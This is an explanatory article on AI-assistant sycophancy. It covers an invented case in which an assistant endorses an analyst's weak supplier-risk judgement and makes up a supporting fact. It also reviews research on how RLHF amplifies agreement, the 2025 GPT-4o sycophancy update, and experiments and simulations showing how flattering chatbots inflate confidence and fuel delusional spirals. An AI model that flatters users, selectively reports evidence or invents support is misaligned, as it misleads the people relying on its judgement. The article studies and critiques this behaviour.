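# When an AI Assistant Endorses a Flawed Decision: False Confidence, Amplified Bias and Lost Accountability

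## What it means for an AI assistant to validate a decision

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer requests in ordinary language. People use them at work to draft, search and calculate, and sometimes to ask whether a judgement they have already formed is sound. Validation means the assistant endorses such a judgement, either by agreeing with it or by supplying reasons or plans for it. This is appropriate when the judgement is sound, and a reviewer who objected to everything would be useless. Validation becomes a problem when the assistant endorses a weak judgement.

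Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a running survey of employees in the United States, reports that as of August 2026, 53% use AI at work for any purpose at least a few times a year. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) finds that users most often turn to AI for writing, research and problem-solving, but "problem-solving" is too broad a category to show how many of them ask AI to judge a decision.

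### An invented example

An analyst at a food company has to judge whether it is safe to buy all of the company's packaging from one supplier. She thinks the risk is low because the supplier has delivered on time for two years and its sales director reassured her on a call. She has not looked at the supplier's accounts and, if pressed, would put her chance of being right at about 60%. She tells an AI assistant that "we think the risk is low" and asks it to confirm this and give the reasons. The assistant replies that the assessment is sound and gives five reasons. One of them, that the supplier has a second factory to fall back on, is false. She pastes the reasons into her report and changes "probably low" to "low".

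The analyst's manager has forty such reports to read and asks the same assistant for a half-page summary. The summary keeps the conclusion and the reasons but omits a footnote where the analyst mentioned the accounts. The board sees one line in a table, "risk low, reviewed twice", and approves the contract, assuming that the manager has checked the accounts. The manager had assumed that the analyst checked them. Eight months later the supplier goes bankrupt, and a director asks why anyone thought the risk was low. The analyst has deleted her conversation with the assistant.

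The route from the analyst's screen to the board's vote is a decision chain, the series of people and systems an assessment passes through before anyone acts on it. Four different harms occurred along this chain, and each can occur without the others.

The analyst came away with false confidence, which is a rise in certainty without a matching rise in accuracy. Her assessment went from "probably low" to "low", although she had learned nothing true about the supplier in between. If her accuracy had risen along with her certainty, the conversation would have helped her, so a finding that people feel surer after consulting an AI is not by itself evidence of harm.

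Her confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, notice and trust evidence that fits what one already believes, also grew and spread. She asked only for reasons in favour and received nothing else. The bias then passed to her manager, who had no preference about packaging suppliers until he read a page that argued for one.

The company lost the manager's independent judgement, meaning an assessment not steered by another assessment of the same question. His review would have been a real second look if he had opened the supplier's accounts before he saw the conclusion. Instead, he and the analyst were exposed to correlated errors, which are mistakes that several reviewers make on the same cases, so that their agreement proves less than it seems to. The correlation here came from using the same assistant, but research on hiring has found that different models can share mistakes too. The problem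 is also hard to catch. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alignment Without Understanding* that flattery between people often happens in meetings, where bystanders can see it and discount it, while a conversation with an assistant usually has no audience. The manager never saw how the analyst had worded her question, which was the best clue to how little the answer was worth.

Lastly, nobody can answer the director's question. Accountability is the ability to establish who made a decision and on what grounds, and to make them answer for it. It depends on a decision record, which contains the evidence, prompts, AI outputs and human reasons that an organisation keeps for a decision. Without that record, the company cannot find out which step failed and so cannot fix it, although the missing record did not cause the supplier's bankruptcy.

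None of this shows that the assistant caused the bad contract. The analyst believed the risk was low before she used the assistant, and she might have written a similar report without it. The manager might still have skimmed the report, and the board might still have approved it. To hold the assistant responsible, someone would have to show what these people would have done without it, which is easy in an experiment with a control group but difficult in a company.

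### Agreement, reasons and invented facts

The assistant did three things for the analyst, and they fail in different ways.

When an AI assistant calls a decision sound without giving reasons, the value of that verdict depends on how readily the assistant approves decisions in general. If it calls nearly every decision sound, the verdict is close to worthless, however well it is phrased.

The assistant also gave the analyst reasons for a conclusion she had already reached. Four of the five may well have been true; the deliveries, for example, were punctual. The problem is that she asked only for reasons to rely on the supplier, and an assistant that can write five of those can usually write five against. Checking each reason separately would not have exposed this omission. Readers of the report would also assume that she based her judgement on these reasons, when she had made it before she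 saw them.

The assistant also invented a supporting fact, the second factory. This is a hallucination, a false statement that a language model produces as if it were fact. It is the easiest of the assistant's contributions to check, with a phone call or a look at a company register. It is also the most likely to mislead people further along the chain, because they have no reason to read it as opinion.

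Hallucination is separate from sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what the user seems to want to hear, even when the evidence does not support it. Du and colleagues complain that computer scientists often conflate the two. A reply is sycophantic if it leans towards pleasing the user, even if every detail is accurate. The two can occur together, as they did with the factory that happened to support the analyst's case. But an assistant that never stated a falsehood could still validate almost any decision by choosing which truths to mention, so reducing hallucination would not by itself solve the problem.

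### Why models agree too readily

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then tune it using reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare two replies to the same request and mark the one they prefer. The developers use these preferences to train a second model, the reward model, to score replies, and they adjust the assistant to produce high-scoring replies more often. If raters even slightly favor replies that agree with the user, the reward model scores those replies higher and the assistant learns to agree more often.

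Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Take a request in which the user has stated something false, and divide the possible replies into those that agree and those that correct. Let p be the chance that the model agrees before tuning, and β the strength of the tuning. For light tuning, their result comes to this:

change in the chance of agreeing ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (average score of agreeing replies − average score of correcting replies)

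So the model becomes more sycophantic when agreement scores better on average than correction. The size of the change also depends on the middle term, which is largest when the model was equally likely to agree or correct, and close to zero when it almost always gave the same kind of reply. A model that reliably gets a fact right will therefore change little on that fact. Its answer on whether a supplier is low risk can presumably change much more, but this is an inference from the formula, and the researchers did not test office judgements.

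The researchers tested how often the scores favour agreement. They took a set of factual questions containing a user's mistake or challenge, generated 64 replies to each that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers then picked the best-scoring reply from larger and larger batches, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Training on ratings therefore does not always push towards agreement, and on most of these prompts it pushed towards correction. The share of prompts that favour agreement could be quite different for questions with no answer key, where raters have more trouble recognising a good correction.

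Sharma and colleagues, whose earlier work Shapira and colleagues cite, found that raters were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for its truthfulness and other qualities. The rater may find such a reply kinder, or may share the user's mistake. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) give another reason in *Position*, a paper on personal advice from AI. Raters judge a single reply on the spot, when affirmation tends to do well, so their ratings cannot reflect whether the advice turned out well weeks later. In their view, models trained this way fail to distinguish support from endorsement. The same distinction applies in offices, where an assistant can acknowledge the work that went into the analyst's report without telling her that its conclusion is right.

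On 25 April 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released an update to its model GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update made the model "noticeably more sycophantic", to the point of validating doubts and urging impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the fault to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a follow-up quoted by the news site Futurism, the company said that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that the changes had weakened its primary signal. This is the company's own diagnosis, but it fits the mechanism well, because the clicks come from the same people whose views the model is judging.

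An AI assistant that tends to agree usually finds a position to agree with in the user's wording. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested this effect by taking 40 yes-or-no questions with no clear answer and rewriting each as ten statements making or denying the same claim. Three models (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) replied to all the questions and statements, and two models graded the replies for sycophancy. Replies to questions showed almost none, while replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher on the grading scale. Scores were higher for statements that included "I believe" than for plain statements, and higher still for those that included "I am convinced". Having the model turn the statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic.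 The institute's shorter account for general readers, also titled *Ask Don't Tell*, says that models appear to infer how committed users are to a position and agree more when users seem more committed. It also notes that the team wrote the prompts for the experiment and studied single messages rather than longer conversations.

Because those questions had no right answer, the experiment could not show whether agreeing with the user makes a model wrong. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) tested this in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*. They put about 42,000 factual questions, each with one checkable answer, to 14 models whose weights anyone can download. Every model did best when the user suggested the right answer and worst when the user suggested a wrong one. Accuracy fell most when the user presented the wrong answer as a shared view, writing "we think the answer is" and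 then "what do we think". Average accuracy with this wording was 28%, which is 29 points below the result for the question alone. Claiming to be an expert made little difference. It also didn't help much to say that the reply was for a very important project, or that the user had already submitted the answer and only wanted to confirm it.

The analyst's message was therefore close to the worst she could have sent, because it stated the conclusion, attributed it to "we" and asked for confirmation. She might have gotten a better answer by asking "how risky is it to depend on this supplier?", but probably not by telling the assistant how much was at stake.

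Researchers disagree about whether sycophancy is declining. Shapira and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which larger models were more sycophantic. Seo and colleagues found that larger models gave in to wrong suggestions less often, and Dubois and colleagues found GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 much less sycophantic than the older GPT-4o. The newer results seem the better guide to current assistants. However, the larger models in the Seo experiments were no better at recovering from their own errors, which matters for anyone using an assistant as a checker. Measured rates of sycophancy also vary widely between tests.

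### How much an endorsement should count

A calculation with invented figures shows how an assistant that agrees too easily gives false confidence even to a user who reasons correctly.

Suppose that a judgement like the analyst's has a 60% chance of being right, and that the assistant endorses 95% of right judgements and 80% of wrong ones. Out of 100 such judgements, the assistant would endorse 57 of the 60 right ones and 32 of the 40 wrong ones, so 57 of its 89 endorsements, or 64%, would go to right judgements. The endorsement should therefore have raised the analyst's confidence from 60% to about 64%.

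She does not know those rates. Suppose she assumes the assistant is a strict reviewer that endorses 90% of right judgements and only 20% of wrong ones. It would then endorse 54 right judgements and 8 wrong ones, so her confidence rises to about 87% (54 out of 62). Her arithmetic is correct, but she is 23 points too confident, only because she overestimates how often the assistant rejects wrong judgements.

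The effect of repetition is easier to follow in odds. Each endorsement multiplies the odds that the judgement is right by a fixed ratio:

new odds = old odds × (share of right judgements endorsed ÷ share of wrong judgements endorsed)

A 60% chance is odds of 1.5 to 1. The strict reviewer's ratio is 90 ÷ 20, or 4.5, and the real assistant's is 95 ÷ 80, or about 1.19. Suppose three offices ask the same assistant the same question and get the same answer, and the board counts this as three independent reviews by a strict reviewer. It multiplies 1.5 by 4.5 three times and gets odds of about 137 to 1, or just over 99%. The correct figure is still 64%, which comes from multiplying 1.5 by 1.19 once, because the first office's answer already determined the other two.

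The board made two mistakes. It counted the repeats as independent, and it mistook a lenient assistant for a strict reviewer. The first mistake alone would have brought it to about 72%, and the second alone to 87%. Either would have left some visible doubt, but the two together removed it.

An agreeable assistant can still be useful. With the same invented rates, it declines to endorse 3 right judgements and 8 wrong ones, so a judgement it declines to endorse has only about a 27% chance of being right. Its objections are therefore far more informative than its agreement, and a user who rewords the request until the assistant gives way is discarding that information.

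In practice nobody in the company knows the two rates, and the experiments on wording suggest that they change with how people ask. An organisation could estimate them by giving the assistant past judgements with known outcomes, worded as its staff would word them, and counting how many of the bad ones it endorses. It would also have to find out how staff respond to an endorsement, since the calculation assumes that they update on it fully, and some will ignore it.

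### Whether the person or the machine leads

Much of the older research on people and machines concerns automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. In the standard examples, which come from aviation, the pilot follows the machine's lead. A pilot shuts down an engine because a warning light calls for it, even though the other gauges read normal, or misses a visible fault because the monitoring system gave no alert.

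When an AI assistant validates a decision, the person has reached a conclusion first and the assistant agrees with it. If an analyst's report is validated this way and turns out to be wrong, the analyst made the error and the assistant then endorsed it. Du and colleagues observe that a human flatterer may steer a conversation towards a chance to give praise, whereas sycophancy in current AI systems is mostly reactive and appears only after the user has expressed a view or feeling.

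The difference affects both blame and remedy. With automation bias, the machine's effect is fairly clear, because without the false warning the pilot would probably have left the engine running. With validation, the person was already inclined to act, and the AI may have added only some certainty or a better-looking case to show others. A common remedy for automation bias is to have people write down their own view before they see the machine's, but this does nothing for someone who arrives with a view and wants support for it. It would be more useful for her to keep that view out of the prompt.

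Validation and automation bias can both occur in the same decision. The analyst reached a conclusion and the assistant agreed with it, which is validation. Her manager had no opinion on the supplier, read the assistant's summary and accepted it without opening the accounts, which is automation bias. An investigator who started with the manager would find a person deferring to a machine, and would need the analyst's original prompt to discover that the conclusion had come from her.

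## An experiment in which an agreeable chatbot raised confidence but not accuracy

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) worked out how the beliefs of someone who reasons correctly would change if they received only supporting evidence. They tested this prediction by giving 557 people a number puzzle. Because the puzzle has a known answer, they could measure confidence and accuracy separately, which is rarely possible with an office decision.

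### The 2-4-6 task

The psychologist Peter Wason published the original puzzle in 1960. He told people that the numbers 2-4-6 obeyed a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" will typically propose 8-10-12 and learn that it fits. Every similar triple will fit too, because Wason's rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Proposing 1-2-3 would have exposed the mistake, but people overwhelmingly proposed triples that matched their guess. According to *Failing to Falsify* (2026), 6 of Wason's 29 participants got the rule right the first time they announced one, and 21 found it eventually.

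The puzzle became a standard illustration of confirmation bias, but later psychologists defended Wason's participants. Looking for cases that should fit a hypothesis is often sensible, and it is close to the best strategy when what one is looking for is rare. It fails when the true rule covers everything the hypothesis does and more, because then every such test succeeds. An AI assistant can affect whether the strategy works by changing the evidence people get back.

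In Batista and Griffiths's version, a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1, rather than the participants, supplied the triples. The hidden rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a triple, typed a guess at the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be correct. The first triple was always 2-4-6, and two more followed. Because participants could not choose triples to confirm their guesses, any slant in the examples had to come from the chatbot.

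The researchers divided participants among five versions of the chatbot, which differed only in their instructions. A final guess counted as correct only if it required the numbers to be even and nothing else, so "even numbers increasing by 2" was wrong.

| Version | Triples the participant saw | Found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Even-number triples from a list prepared in advance | 29.5% |
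| Disconfirming | Triples that obeyed the rule but broke the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | The chatbot's own choice, with instructions to praise the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| Confirming | Triples that obeyed the rule and fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Default | The chatbot's own choice, with no instructions beyond running the game | 5.9% |

People who saw random triples found the rule five times as often as people who used the default chatbot. Batista and Griffiths had not listed this comparison among their advance hypotheses, but the gap is much too large to be due to chance. Dropout is a bigger concern, because about 16% of the random group left before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the confirming group, and those who left may have been the most confused. But even if a sixth of the random group left and all of them would have failed,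 the group's success rate would still be about 25%, four times the default group's.

The evidence for the smaller differences is weaker. The difference between confirming and disconfirming triples was not statistically significant. The difference between the default chatbot and disconfirming triples was significant only on a one-sided test, which checks for a difference in just the predicted direction.

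One likely reason random triples worked better than triples chosen to contradict the participant is that a contradiction can be too narrow. For someone who guesses "increases by 2", the researchers give 2-8-14 as a disconfirming triple, but those numbers still rise in equal steps, so the participant may guess "equal steps" next. A random triple such as 48-6-30 would rule out both guesses.

Praise does not seem to have kept people from finding the rule. The agreeable chatbot was instructed to make participants feel intelligent and correct, and its users did, if anything, slightly better than the default group.

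### How much confidence rose

Between the first round and the third, average confidence rose by 9.5 points with the confirming chatbot and by 5.4 points with the default one. It fell by 20.6 points with disconfirming triples and by 56.8 with random ones.

Confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points among users of the default chatbot, a small change that varied widely from person to person. The standard deviation was 22.7 points, about four times the average change, which gives a standardised effect (the average divided by the standard deviation) of d = 0.24. With 105 people in the group, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 10 points. If the changes followed a bell curve, roughly two in five of these people became less confident. So the default chatbot did not make most of its users much surer, but their average confidence rose slightly even though 94% of them ended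 with a wrong answer.

Confidence in the random group fell by an average of 56.8 points. Because the scale stops at zero, the group's average confidence must have been at least 56.8 at the start, when participants had seen only one triple. If the other groups started at a similar level, most of the false confidence existed before the chatbot chose any examples, and the default chatbot's main effect was to leave in place confidence that random examples would have removed.

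The experiment had no group that worked without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether the default chatbot left people worse off than working alone. The researchers also scored only the final guesses, not the first ones. On accuracy, they showed only that people who used the default chatbot ended up right far less often than people who saw an unbiased sample.

Batista and Griffiths go further and conclude that an unmodified chatbot behaves like one explicitly told to confirm. The two groups had similar results, but the equivalence test allowed differences of about 12 percentage points in discovery and 11 points in confidence, twice the default group's own figures. Similar outcomes are also only indirect evidence of similar behavior. A count of how many of the default chatbot's triples fitted the participants' guesses would be better evidence.

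### Why supporting examples mislead a careful reasoner

The mathematical argument assumes a user with no confirmation bias at all, who follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. Write h for a hypothesis, d for an example, and p(d|h) for the chance of seeing that example if h is true. Then:

new belief in h ∝ old belief in h × p(d|h)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to"; the user rescales the results so that her beliefs add up to 100%. After n examples, the log of her belief in h equals the log of her starting belief, plus the sum of log p(d|h) over all the examples, plus a constant.

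An impartial assistant draws its examples from the true process. Over many examples, that sum is highest for the hypothesis that best predicts the true process, so the user's belief converges on the truth, as long as the truth is among the hypotheses she considers.

Suppose the user states a hypothesis, h\*, and the assistant draws its examples from p(d|h\*), the distribution that would hold if h\* were true. The user doesn't know this and updates as before. The sum is now highest for h\*, so her belief converges on whatever hypothesis she stated.

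An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that only two rules are possible, a narrow one that fits 50 triples and the true one, which fits those 50 and 450 others. The user gives the narrow rule a 10% chance but mentions it to the assistant, which then shows her triples drawn at random from the 50. Each has a 1 in 50 chance of turning up if the narrow rule is true, and a 1 in 500 chance if the broad rule is true and the triples are a fair sample of it. She believes that they are a fair sample, so each one multiplies the odds for the narrow rule by ten:

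| Examples seen | Odds for the narrow rule | Belief in the narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 10 to 9 | 53% |
| 2 | 100 to 9 | 92% |
| 3 | 1,000 to 9 | 99% |

She has learned nothing, because the assistant would have shown her the same triples whichever rule was true. If the examples had been drawn at random from all 500 triples, each would have had a 90% chance of falling outside the narrow rule and refuting it. The chance of all three fitting the narrow rule would have been one in a thousand.

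Batista and Griffiths also prove that across many such users the average belief does not move at all:

average of p(h|d₀, d₁) = p(h|d₀)

Here d₀ is the evidence the users began with and d₁ is the assistant's first example. Suppose 100 users like the one above name the two rules in proportion to their beliefs. Ten name the narrow rule and receive an example of it, which raises their belief in that rule to 53%. The other 90 name the true rule and receive examples of that. Nine of those examples also fit the narrow rule, so nine more users rise to 53%. The other 81 examples rule it out, so those users drop to zero. The average across all 100 users is still 10%. Individual users have become much surer, in opposite directions, but the group as a whole is no closer to the truth.

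The factor of ten depends on how the user thinks the assistant chose its examples. In *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions*, Hayes, Navarro and colleagues (2019) give the example of someone who learns that dogs and wolves both produce a certain chemical. If a helpful teacher picked the two from a list of animals that produce it, the evidence favours "all canines" over "all mammals" by nearly 20,000 to 1, because two canines would be an unlikely draw from a list of 5,000 mammals. If somebody picked the two animals at random and they turned out to produce it, the evidence favours neither hypothesis.

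People respond to this difference when they know about it. Hayes and colleagues told some of their 184 participants that the examples were deliberately chosen to illustrate a property, and others that they were random. The first group generalised more cautiously to the wider category, rating the conclusion 4.3 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.2 for the second group. A user who knew that her assistant picked only triples that fitted her guess should likewise see that each had a 1 in 50 chance of appearing under either rule, so her belief would stay at 10%.

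Real people's confidence also moves much less than the table suggests. Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, found broad support for the principle behind the tenfold step, that a narrower hypothesis gains more from each example it fits. But the step seems smaller in practice. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) describes AI agents that used 272,700 responses to search for a model of people's answers in a similar number game. In one model they found, each example counts as weaker evidence than it would for an ideal reasoner. The participants in the 2-4-6 experiment also began fairly confident, so they had less room to rise.

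### Spiralling in longer conversations

In the experiment, the chatbot chose two examples. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated conversations of 100 rounds to explain why some people came to hold outlandish beliefs with great confidence after long exchanges with a chatbot.

The simulated user starts undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each round she voices one of them, with a probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot looks at two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth, and reports one. In an impartial reply it picks one at random and reports it accurately. In a sycophantic reply it reports whatever will most strengthen the view she just voiced, even if it has to invent the report. The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies from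 0 to 100% and ran 10,000 conversations at each level. They counted a "catastrophic" spiral whenever the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim.

A user who believes the chatbot is impartial multiplies her odds on the false claim by 1.5 with each misleading report, so she becomes 99% confident in it once misleading reports outnumber accurate ones by twelve. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened significantly more often when 10% of replies were sycophantic, and in half of all conversations when every reply was. A chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of her views, did less damage. A sycophantic chatbot does more because a user who leans slightly toward the false claim is more likely to voice it, and the chatbot then gives her more support for it.

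In the other half of the fully sycophantic conversations, the user ended up nearly certain of the true claim, because the user had leaned toward it at first. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*, an article for general readers, is therefore wrong to say the model proves that the spiral is "structurally guaranteed".

Chandra and colleagues then restricted the chatbot to true facts. Spirals became rarer but still increased with sycophancy, because the chatbot could usually support the false claim without inventing anything. In their model, it chooses between two facts, and there is a 64% chance that at least one of them supports the false claim.

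Next they simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic, but not how often. In each round she revises her estimate of its sycophancy along with her belief about the claim. If the chatbot is highly sycophantic, she notices that its reports keep matching her own opinions and stops relying on them, and on average she stays undecided. Spirals were far rarer than for the unsuspecting user, but when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. At those levels the chatbot is useful often enough that she keeps listening, and an unlucky run of reports can still convince her of the false claim. A chatbot restricted to true facts misled the wary user more often than one that could invent them, probably because selective reporting is harder to detect than fabrication.

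In another model, wary users fare better. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, assume that a user knows from experience how far an assistant's advice usually leans toward her view, and subtracts that amount. Two users with opposite views then move closer together on average, even if the assistant is very sycophantic, as long as it is no more sycophantic than they expect. The two models are compatible because this one describes the average user and the other counts the rare users who go badly wrong. A company that makes thousands of decisions with an assistant's help would have reason to care about both the average result and the rare bad errors.

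Some evidence of this feedback comes from outside simulations. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) fitted statistical models to the chat logs of people with delusions, in which 15% of the users' messages and 29% of the chatbots' endorsed a delusion. A model in which each side influenced the other fitted the logs significantly better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot. Because everyone in the sample had already become delusional, the study can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

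### From number triples to office decisions

Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that their task is abstract and the stakes low. Participants earned $1.10 for about five minutes' work and had no reason to care which rule was right. Someone who has spent a month on a proposal has a stronger prior view, which may be harder for an assistant to shift, but they may also push the assistant harder to agree. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

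The chatbot was also the participants' only source of examples. They could not test a triple of their own or ask for one that contradicted their guess. An analyst judging a supplier can read its accounts, call a competitor or ask the assistant for arguments against the supplier. The experiment shows what happens when people make no such checks, but not how often they make them at work.

The biggest difference is that the chatbot selected examples rather than judging a plan. When an assistant only calls a decision sound, it gives the user no sample of evidence to misread, so the earlier calculation about endorsements applies. The derivation fits better when the assistant gives reasons. For example, five reasons to trust a supplier, picked from a longer list of reasons for and against, resemble triples picked to fit a guess.

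Even then, the analyst who asked for reasons in favour knows how the assistant chose them and can discount them, as Hayes and colleagues' participants did when they learned how their examples had been chosen. Her manager never saw her request. He is closer to the user in the derivation, who mistakes a selected sample for a fair one, and he may end up more confident than she is.

The puzzle also suggests a way to test the reasons. Each confirming triple was worthless because it would have appeared whether the guess was right or wrong. Two years of punctual deliveries may be similarly weak evidence, since a supplier can deliver on time until shortly before it fails. For each reason, the analyst or her manager could ask how likely they would be to see the same thing if the supplier were in trouble. The nearest equivalent of a random triple would be evidence that nobody picked with the conclusion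 in mind, such as the supplier's full accounts.

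## Experiments that disagree about whether agreeable AI advice harms decisions

The chatbot in the 2-4-6 experiment chose examples for a puzzle, but in other experiments people have asked chatbots for advice about quarrels, politics, money and their own writing. The researchers disagree about whether agreeable advice does harm. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that it made people surer they were in the right in a conflict and less willing to repair it. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people moved away from their first inclination and gave more accurate answers after talking to a chatbot with a measurable lean towards their own view. Both results can be true, because the two teams compared the chatbot with different alternatives.

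### How often assistants take the user's side

In a *Science* paper, Cheng and colleagues tested how often 11 models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. They used 3,027 requests for personal advice, 6,560 statements about harmful actions such as faking a supervisor's signature, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who behaved badly. Readers had blamed the person posting in every case. A language model sorted the replies, and the researchers calculated how many of those taking a clear position endorsed the user's action, as a percentage.

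On the advice requests, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. The models sided with the poster on 51% of the Reddit posts and endorsed 47% of the harmful actions. The paper's headline claim that AI affirms users "49% more often than humans" apparently comes from averaging 48, 51 and 47. If so, the 49% is a gap in percentage points. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported it as a relative increase, but on the advice requests the relative increase would be more than 100%. These requests are the fairest comparison with people, because the researchers picked Reddit posts whose verdicts went against the poster, which fixed the human rate at zero.

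The 47% figure for harmful actions is also easy to misread. For a typical model, it is based on only 1,432 of the 6,560 replies, presumably because the rest took no clear position. If so, the models endorsed roughly one in ten of the harmful actions.

A single model's measured rate of sycophancy depends heavily on what researchers count. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, ran several existing tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini with no special instructions. It agreed with the user's stated view on 72 to 80% of opinion questions, where 50% would be neutral. When users said they really liked a piece of work, the model's feedback became more positive in 95% of the comparisons that showed any difference. But when the researchers described the same personal conflict from each side in turn, the model told both parties they were not in the wrong in only 25% of cases.

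Some counts also include agreement that was justified. SycEval, a test on mathematics and medical questions, found sycophancy in 58% of interactions, but that figure includes cases where the user was right to correct the model (Iyer, 2025, *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*). Nearly all such tests also send prompts through the programming interface that software developers use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared that interface with the ordinary chat window in 56 long conversations with two ChatGPT models and found large differences in how the models responded to delusional and conspiratorial thinking. A published rate is therefore a poor guide to how often an assistant will back a weak judgement in a particular office.

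### Advice about personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues followed their test of the models with three experiments on people. In the first two, participants imagined being the poster in one of four Reddit disputes. In each dispute, readers had blamed the poster, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Each participant read either a reply that affirmed the poster's behaviour or one that agreed with the readers, then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. One of these experiments also varied the tone of the reply, which was either warm and human or neutral and machine-like. In the other, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply.

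In the third experiment, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either affirmed their actions or disapproved of them. The affirming version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

The figures below are differences on a seven-point scale between people who received affirmation and those who received disapproval, with the relative change in brackets.

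| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, stated author varied | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, about which people already had views. Neither the reply's tone nor the belief that a person had written it made a significant difference to either outcome. In their messages to the other party, 75% of people who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirming ones. This may be because affirming replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

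In the imagined disputes, the readers' verdict is a rough standard for who was wrong, and affirmation moved people away from that verdict. The real conflicts have no such standard. Some participants had presumably behaved well, and the disapproving chatbot may have persuaded a few of them to apologize unnecessarily. So the third experiment shows that the chatbot influenced people, but not that the people it affirmed made a mistake.

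It also doesn't show which of the two chatbots influenced people. If affirmation raises people's sense of being right and disapproval lowers it, comparing the two chatbots gives only the sum of both effects. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that readers often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), a team that included Cheng and Lee, built a neutral version for a later project, *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. GPT-4o wrote an ordinary reply, and a second step removed any validating language. In a study of 1,099 people, those who had one conversation with a sycophantic version were no more likely to blame the other person, and no less likely to consider that person's perspective, than those who used the neutral version. The team also ran a three-week study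 with 1,364 people on topics where uncritical support could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Users of the sycophantic version felt no more certain of their views than users of the neutral one, although they felt more certain than users of a version that challenged them. They did report stronger intentions to act on the advice.

These results do not overturn the earlier ones, because blaming someone else is not quite the opposite of feeling in the right. But they suggest that much of the original difference arose because disapproval made people reconsider. An assistant that merely doesn't object may have nearly the same effect as one that agrees.

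### Conversations about politics

Experiments on political opinions can separate the two effects. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people in total. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, describes the designs. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it before and after a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with the ordinary chatbot, another with a version that validated their opinions, and another with a version that questioned them. A control group talked to a chatbot about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and added abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

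According to Iyer, the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and people 4.04 points more certain of them. The questioning chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. Without that control group, the researchers would have seen a gap in extremity of about 5 points between the two chatbots and might have attributed all of it to sycophancy, when nearly half came from the questioning.

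The ordinary GPT-4o did not significantly increase extremity, which surprised the researchers. Iyer concludes that the model was not sycophantic in this setting, but that doesn't follow, since a chatbot can lean towards a user's opinion without changing it.

Because gun control has no correct answer, nobody can say whether the extra certainty was false confidence. The closest result to a measurable error is that the sycophantic chatbots made people more inclined to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for the same effect over three weeks and did not find it when they compared sycophantic chatbots with their neutral one.

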